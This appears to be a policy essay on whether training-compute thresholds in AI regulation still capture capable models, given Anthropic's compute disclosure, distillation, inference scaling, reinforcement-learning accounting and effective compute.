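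The best argument for keeping a high threshold, even though it will miss some capable models, is that regulators would see each new danger early, at the few companies most likely to produce it. But the argument works only if the leading companies' models are above the threshold.

### The McCandlish disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Many had taken considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, so the low number doesn't come from leaving out reinforcement learning.

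According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage somewhat, but thought the issue was too important to keep secret. McCandlish said much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article published the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a company that placed no limits on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any one model. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

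Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. The $70 million that Heim and Koessler give as the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is less than 1% of that quarter's total. Much of the money pays for serving customers, but a company can spend large sums on compute without any one of its models crossing the threshold.

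McCandlish didn't say which models were below 10²⁶, and "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training runs, suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more compute than that, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. If that is right, the threshold covers Anthropic's strongest models for now. But Nesov estimates that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a new model as capable as Fable 5.0 would take only about 10²⁶ FLOP.

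Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but lowered the estimate after the disclosure, so even careful outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

### Should the threshold go down or up?

Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower the compute threshold. IT之家 reports that the company called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers since June 2026. McCandlish argued that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

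The disclosure supports Anthropic's premise that 10²⁶ is too high to cover all the leading models. It doesn't show that 10²⁵ is low enough, or that it would stay low enough for long. Cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for about two years of progress if algorithms improve by 3× a year, and one year if they improve by 10×.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal safety legislation. Sacks argued that the rules would reach smaller companies and independent developers, who would find it harder than the big labs to absorb the cost, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article also reports that the threshold is about 1% of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models.

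That comparison is misleading. OpenAI and Google keep their figures secret, so some company may well have used 10²⁷ FLOP, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. But four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish revealed that frontier models had taken less than a tenth of that amount. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may be weaker than the leading models, but it is not necessarily anywhere near 100 times further from being dangerous.

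Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If the price of compute has kept falling as Heim and Koessler expected, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost less than $4 million today. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and a fixed compliance cost would be a greater burden on it than on Anthropic. But Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If the law defined them by revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, most start-ups would be exempt.

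Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite change for the EU, raising its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports. That paper criticizes the EU threshold for staying fixed while frontier training runs keep growing. If both this proposal and Anthropic's were adopted, the United States and the EU would swap thresholds.

By Epoch's May count, the European proposal would cut the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk from about eighteen to three. This would sharply reduce needless coverage, but it would also remove the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission would then have to designate those models one by one.

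Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A lawmaker worried about one ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve. A lawmaker who only wants to watch the few most advanced companies should keep the threshold near the size of their training runs, which has usually meant raising it. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year and training runs grow 4×, the ratio between these two thresholds grows 12× a year.

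## Does distillation let powerful models fall below the line?

Better algorithms lower the compute that every developer needs to reach a given capability. Distillation lowers it further for developers who can train a new model on the outputs of someone else's. The new model may stay far below a compute threshold even if the older one was above it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer gathers prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks. A stronger model, the teacher, writes an answer to each one, usually with its reasoning. The developer throws out the wrong or badly written answers, then trains a weaker model, the student, on the rest as on any other text, adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each token more accurately.

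This needs only text from the teacher, so any customer of a chatbot can try it. A developer who also has the teacher's weights can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 4%, which gives the student more information than the word "Canberra" alone. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) lists training on these probabilities among several variants, along with training on text that the student writes.

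A model can learn more from another model's reasoning than from final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school maths. When trained only on questions and final answers, it solved 3% of the test problems. When trained on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it solved between 52% and 55%. It had scored below 1% before this training, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On a harder maths test, this reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

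*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a smaller effect for models that carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks after training on the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% without it. When the teacher had a larger budget for thinking, the student completed only 24.4%. The researchers suspect that the teacher then put less of its reasoning into the visible text. If so, a company can make its models harder to copy by hiding their reasoning, though a student would still learn something from the answers.

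Student models rarely learn all of their teacher's abilities. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a teacher that scored 88.6 on a checklist for good summaries produced a student that scored 75.1. Another teacher's student wrote worse summaries than the first but was better at sorting articles into categories. A bigger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. According to *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), small models sometimes learn more from short, simple reasoning than from the long reasoning of a much stronger model.

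None of these experiments tested dangerous abilities, so they don't show how well a student would learn to help with a bioweapon. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns that distilled models may gain a frontier model's capabilities without its guardrails. The student's developer can easily cause this by leaving the teacher's refusals out of the training data.

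### From DeepSeek-R1 to industrial distillation

Lawmakers began to pay attention to distillation in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also released six small models, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, training a 32-billion-parameter student on all of them once would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A single A100 chip running at its rated speed could do that in about eight weeks.

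In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillation on a much larger scale. They say DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they say that at this scale it has made training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

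Washington has mostly treated distillation as theft. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill from April 2026 that would have the government list foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities, and allow sanctions against them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October members of both parties proposed federal guidance on countering such extraction. These measures could make distillation harder for foreign rivals, but they don't set the safety duties that apply to a student model or cover companies that distil their own models.

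### What counts towards the student's total

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them adds 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher generated ten times as many tokens and the developer kept only the best tenth, generation took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

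Training the teacher on 50 trillion tokens took 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than everything else combined.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The student's training and the text it trained on | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The student's training and all the teacher's text, with nine-tenths discarded | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
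| The student's training, the text it trained on and the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The student is equally capable in every row, but its legal status depends on the accounting.

The European Union uses the third method. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer deciding whether its model poses systemic risk must count the compute used to generate any private synthetic data, even data it discarded, but need not count the compute used to train a teacher model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

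The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. The developer in the example could therefore bring its total back to 2.7 × 10²⁴ by publishing the teacher's text, though this would also help its competitors.

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's text makes little difference when a student learns from a modest amount of it. A developer who buys 10 billion tokens from the same 400-billion-parameter teacher would add 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to the student's total, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. The developer may also have to guess this figure, since companies rarely reveal how large their models are.

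The Commission's treatment of teacher models is odd given another of its rules. A developer that builds a new model from an old model's weights must add the old model's training compute to the total. If it instead trains the new model on the old one's outputs, it adds only the compute used to generate them, even though both methods reuse the work done in training the old model.

But regulators have a good reason not to count the teacher's training. Counting it would put every student of a large teacher above the threshold, including a tiny model that only summarizes emails, so the rules would cover many models unnecessarily.

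### When someone modifies an existing model

Many developers fine-tune an existing model. The Commission considers them providers of a new model, with legal duties of their own, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too.

If the original model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third is 4 × 10²⁵, four times the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. It therefore becomes a provider at a twelfth of the compute that applies to a modifier that knows or can estimate the figure.

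The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that fine-tuning with far less compute has materially changed what some models can do. DeepSeek's small models are an example. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter one took an estimated 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of even the lowest fallback figure, a third of 10²³ FLOP.

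*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggested that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The paper chose this figure because about 14% more pre-training compute measurably improves a model's predictions. But fine-tuning on carefully chosen data can achieve much more per operation than ordinary pre-training. The paper cites one method that drastically improved performance using 1% of the original compute or less, which a 15% rule would also miss.

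### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to cover distilled models explicitly. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or any model distilled from such a model. The version the Senate passed in June covered a distilled model only if its own final training run cost more than $5 million.

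It would probably have exempted the student in the example too. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the student's 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $1.9 million. The teacher would have cost about $84 million, which is too little for it to count as a frontier model. The bill used average published cloud prices, which may be higher than the price they assumed, so both models could have come closer to the line.

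CSIS thinks legislators added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, but it probably could not have covered R1. The clause applied only if the teacher model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above that threshold at the end of December 2024, three weeks before R1 came out. The bill's duties also fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that made one excellent student model for $6 million would have had none.

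Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended law on 27 March 2026 that dropped the clause. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law now counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10²⁶ threshold, as California's does. It takes effect in January 2027. A company could still distil a model far above the threshold into one far below it, which the law's definition would not cover.

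### Should the law name distillation?

The best reason for the law to name distillation is that a company can otherwise choose which of its models the law covers. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold but never releases. The company sells only the student, which is below the threshold but may be almost as capable. They propose that a student should have the same duties as any teacher above the threshold, even a secret one.

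CSIS gives the main reason against a rule that mentions only distillation. Developers may find another way to build small, powerful models, and the rule would not cover them. New York's definition of distillation already had gaps of this kind. It covered "supervised" learning from a larger model that gave a smaller one similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer could argue that its student model learned through reinforcement, was no smaller than its teacher, or was less capable.

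The teacher model can also be hard to identify. The internet now contains a lot of text written by AI models, so a new model may have learned from dozens of them without its developer intending it. Even a developer that bought all its synthetic data from one company may not know whether that company's model was above 10²⁶.

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose making the threshold about ten times lower for models that use distillation. The EU's threshold for these models would then be 10²⁴ FLOP, which the student in the example exceeds, and nobody would need to know the teacher's training compute. But the tenfold figure is weakly supported. It comes partly from older student models that were about a tenth of their teachers' size, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones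 for the same performance, which would justify a threshold only 2.5 times lower.

On balance, distillation is a poor basis for deciding which models a law covers, but regulators should still ask about it. A developer could report which models generated its training data and roughly how much they generated. If a regulator learned that a small model had been distilled from a very strong one, it could have the small model tested. The EU is better placed than American states to act on such a report, because the Commission can designate individual models below its threshold.

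### How other measures handle distilled models

Tests still work because they measure what the student can do, regardless of how it learned, but they have to match the danger. In *The Distillation Game*, the student's big improvement on easy maths would have been a bad guide to its performance on hard maths. Regulators also need to test the student itself, since its teacher's results reveal little about which abilities and safeguards it kept. If the law requires tests only above a compute threshold, the student may go untested.

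A calendar-based rule, such as a duty to retest a model every six months, works equally well for teacher models and the students distilled from them, but it gives no way to tell which students need testing.

User numbers can reveal a cheap model that has become popular, as long as its developer runs it as an online service. Users of open-weight models are much harder to count, because people can download these models and run them on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. A user count would therefore miss some of the same distilled models that a compute threshold misses.

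## What if a model becomes more capable by computing longer on each task?

Inference scaling improves a finished model's performance by letting it compute longer on each task. This adds nothing to the model's training compute, so a model below a training-compute threshold stays below it no matter how much computation it uses to answer a question.

### Ways to spend more on a task

A model can work for longer on a single attempt, writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, catching its mistakes and revising its draft. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and a checking program, another model or a simple vote picks the answer.

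If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance and a hundred give 99%. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy when checking whether a program has broken into a computer but hard when choosing the best of a hundred medical opinions.

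Teams of agents combine both methods. An agent is a model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line, and sees the results of each step before taking the next. In a team, one copy of the model might divide up a project, others might work on the parts for hours, and another might check the results. Most published measurements cover single agents, so they may understate what a well-organised team can do.

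### How much the extra computation helps

Some of the most careful measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Each model worked on every task ten times and could keep submitting new answers. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right.

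| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

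The two software tests show small gains partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model has little way to check its own medical advice.

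The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on only 12 problems, and its margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. The researchers also counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model couldn't tell which one. This is reasonable for hacking, where success is obvious, but generous for most other work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't.

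The results for hacking are more worrying. McFadyen and colleagues also evaluated ten models on 71 cybersecurity exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

### How far inference can replace training

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that a single technique could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of 10. They thought combining techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For tasks with easy, reliable checks, they thought a million times more inference compute might replace a thousand times more training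 compute.

A newer paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), reached a similar estimate by comparing models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens over the test. Models trained with a tenth as much compute used 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25, which doesn't match those token counts.

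The example below applies the factor of 14 to two invented models, using the formulas 6 × N × D for training and 2 × N per token for inference.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens written per problem | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Compute per problem (FLOP) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

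The two models do equally well, but only the large one is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The small model uses 14 times as many tokens per problem but only 2.8 times as much compute, because each of its tokens takes a fifth as much. The real difference in compute would be somewhat larger, since compute per token also rises with the length of the text.

Training the small model instead of the large one saves about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the small model then needs an extra 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each problem. The extra compute would cancel out the saving after about 30 billion problems. A company with a very popular chatbot could reach that number in weeks, so it would use less compute overall by training the large model. For a criminal group with a thousand problems, the extra compute would be negligible.

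The factor of 14 is only a rough guide. It comes from one science test, relies on outside estimates of training compute, and doesn't separate older models from newer ones with better methods. The exchange rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more.

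In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) imagines a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla's data make this look unlikely for most tasks, because scores level off as inference increases and models with more training do better at every token budget. But the data don't cover repeated attempts with a filter to pick the best one, where Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to replace the most training. Hacking can often be done this way.

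### Inference after release and inference during training

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that the effect of inference scaling on regulation depends on whether developers use the extra computation for customers' tasks after a model's release or to produce training data for the next model.

If most compute goes to customers' tasks, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. The first systems to match people at a job would be expensive to run. If each task took 100 times as much inference, a company's chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks this could give governments a chance to study such systems before they transform the economy.

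That chance might not last long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a combined set of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. At a 73-fold annual fall, a system that costs ten times a worker's wage would cost the same as that wage in about six months.

Heavy use of inference would also make open-weight models and stolen weights less attractive, since people who got the weights free would still have to pay to run them. But Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few very good answers, such as someone trying to build a biological weapon. They can afford to spend a lot on each question, so more of the available models become dangerous in their hands.

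When developers use inference during training, they let a model compute for a long time on each task, keep its best work, and train a new model to produce work of that quality with less computation. They can then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it searched through many possible moves to find good ones, then trained itself to pick those moves without searching. By the end, the network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055, but the program was still far better with search, at 5,185.

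Nobody has shown that this loop would improve language models as much. If it did, the weights would hold the new ability, so theft or open release would matter more again, and the first very capable systems would be cheaper to run. Compute thresholds would also work better, because the EU counts this kind of inference as training.

But outsiders might not know how far a company had got. Ord says that the EU's threshold leads to oversight only once a model is on the European market, so a company could go through several rounds in private. *Beyond Training* cites a contrary legal analysis, under which the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions.

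Developers seem to be improving what models can do with both large and small token budgets. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did. Newer models can also do more with a small budget. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of short cyber exercises with only 2.5 million tokens each.

### Does reinforcement learning count as training?

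When a model generates attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, it does the same computation as when it answers a customer. Learning from those attempts uses only about six of the ten operations per parameter for each token.

A model's legal status can depend on whether reinforcement learning counts toward its training compute. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, around 10²⁶ FLOP. Leaving out reinforcement learning would roughly halve the total.

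California's SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. The European Commission counts more toward its 10²⁵ threshold, generally including all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It leaves out safety tests and the training of separate reward models, which score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" towards the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. This seems to exclude the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. If a model with 100 billion parameters were trained this way on 1 trillion tokens, the developer would count 10²⁴ FLOP towards the higher threshold but perhaps only 6 × 10²³ towards the lower one.

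The guidelines don't say whether to count the computation used to run a model that grades the attempts. *Thomson* (2026) reports that each stage of reinforcement learning used 32 extra chips just for grading, and includes them in its total under the EU's method. Another developer could leave them out and report a lower figure for the same work.

Computation used for inference could later count toward a new model's training total. If a company answers a customer's question and later trains a new model on that private conversation, the EU's rule on synthetic data would seem to add the computation used to write the answer to the new model's total.

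The Commission's one-third rule for modified models also leaves a gap when a company applies reinforcement learning to someone else's open-weight model. The company could take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but the original developer stayed below it and the company added less than a third of the original compute.

One way to close this gap is to limit post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would ban any training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Those limits are meant to halt AI progress, so they are far too low for an ordinary safety law, but such a law could also set separate limits for training and post-training, at higher levels.

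### A test score depends on the budget

A rule based on test results has a similar problem, because the same model can get very different scores with different token budgets. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cyber exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

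Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

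A model can cross a capability threshold after its evaluation without further training if it is given more tokens per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If a scaling policy required stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, this model would be below the threshold at 2 million tokens and cross it at about 14 million.

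Such budgets are inexpensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford budgets that only a well-funded group would use today. A rule that requires new tests only after new training would not cover this change.

This evidence comes mostly from hacking, where models can easily check their own work. AISI notes that results from the evaluation group METR suggest some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

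### What regulators would need to see

Lawmakers could try to include inference in the compute total, but there is no single figure to add, because a task can be anything from a one-line reply to a week of work. A model's total inference across all users mostly reflects how popular it is. A regulator could instead take the most compute a model can use on one task and convert it into an equivalent amount of training. It would need to know the limit each company sets. It would also need to know how well inference replaces training for each kind of task, which researchers can't yet estimate well.

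Ord suggests a simpler version, which would keep the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for most models but lower it, to 10²⁴ for example, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. Regulators would need to know only how much pre-training a model had and whether its developer had trained it to reason at length. But leading developers now routinely train models this way, so the lower threshold would cover nearly every serious model. Ord also concedes that the change would make a clear rule less clear.

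Testing models at a stated budget is more practical. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute. AISI wants evaluators to report how scores change as the budget grows, and is working out the smallest budget at which tests can show the hardest tasks a model can do. A regulator would need to know the budget, the number of attempts, the tools and feedback the model had, and whether its score was still rising when the test ended.

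The rule would also have to specify the budget's unit, such as tokens or dollars. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) notes that the tokens a model reads are cheaper than those it writes. For GPT-5.4 mini, reading a token costs a sixth as much as writing one, so a million tokens would cost about 3.7 times as much if the model wrote 90% of them as if it read 90%. A budget in dollars would be easier to compare with what an attacker could spend, but regulators would have to update the tests as prices fell.

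Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle for tests of this size. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550. Tests with week-long tasks would cost far more. The larger problem is that rules usually require tests only for models above a compute threshold, so the small model in the earlier example might never be tested.

Governments could also put duties on the companies that run models for others. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen of them build on technology that a major provider already sells. For example, all four providers in the survey record how many tokens each request uses and can link requests to an account. A regulator could require them to keep these records and report unusually heavy use.

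To find heavy users, the regulator would need to see each customer's total use across all their accounts and providers. This is harder than monitoring training, which involves a few customers with very large jobs. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, often from automated programs, and reading them raises privacy problems. Activity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

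Heavy use is a poor sign of danger. A thousand employees who each use a million tokens a day use a billion between them, while a hacker who makes ten attempts at 50 million tokens each uses half that. Token records would be more useful for investigating someone already under suspicion than for deciding whom to suspect.

Ansari also found that none of the twenty measures would be adequate against a state that ran the models itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips would escape duties that apply only to commercial providers, and could give it as much compute as their resources allowed.

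## Can compute be corrected for better algorithms?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because it measures only the number of operations, not how well a developer uses them. Researchers and companies have tried to fix this by adjusting the count for better methods, letting the threshold move with the largest models, or replacing compute with a measure of capability.

### Effective compute

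A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed to make a model just as good. In symbols,

E = m × C

Effective compute is C × m, where C is the number of operations the developer used and m is an efficiency multiplier relative to the methods of a chosen base year. If a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the methods of 2023 would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, then m is 5 and the effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. This model would meet a threshold of 10²⁶ effective FLOP but not an ordinary threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

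A developer can estimate m from its own training runs. It trains several small models with the old methods, using a different amount of compute for each, and measures their loss, which is their average error in predicting the next token. It then fits a scaling curve to the results:

L = L₀ + A / Cᵅ

L₀ is a floor that no amount of training gets below, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The developer then measures the loss of a model made with the new methods and reads off the curve how much compute the old methods would have needed. With an invented α of 0.1, the old methods might give these results:

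| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.63 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.50 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.40 |

If the new model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its loss is 0.40 above the floor, its multiplier is 5.

The curve is very flat, so a small error in the loss produces a large error in effective compute. In this example, four times as much compute lowers the loss above the floor by only 13%, so a developer that got this loss wrong by 15% would get the effective compute wrong by a factor of four. The top of the curve is also an extrapolation, since nobody wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP using obsolete methods just to measure its loss.

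The multiplier also depends on what the developer measures. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses the common definition, which is based on loss. But Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability despite having roughly the same loss. The two models therefore have about the same effective compute when measured by loss, but o3 has far more when measured by the index, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

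A lawmaker would have to choose between these versions, and both have drawbacks. According to Heim and Koessler, loss changes smoothly and is fairly easy to measure, but effective compute based on loss looks more sophisticated than plain training compute and is only about as good a guide to risk. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, but their results can jump suddenly, depend on how the tester prompts the model, and are easier for a company to manipulate.

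### Why outsiders can hardly check it

An outsider checking a multiplier would need the old scaling curve, the new model's results and enough knowledge of both methods to tell whether the comparison was fair. Companies guard all of this because it would help their competitors. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov had to guess at chips, model size and profit margins.

Even an outsider with special access may not be able to show the public the evidence for its findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence about how fast its research was moving. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

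A legal threshold would also give companies a reason to keep m low. A company could do this by comparing its new model with an unusually good old one, or by choosing a test on which its new methods helped least. Heim and Koessler call effective compute highly promising and suggest it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on an agreed basket of benchmarks. But for now, they advise regulators not to use it and consider it better suited to companies' internal policies.

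### How companies used it to schedule tests

Several companies' scaling policies required new tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute had grown by a set factor. Most also required retesting after a set time, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | None |
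| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| NAVER, June 2024 | 6×, with compute as a guide to performance | 3 months |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4× | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar progress |

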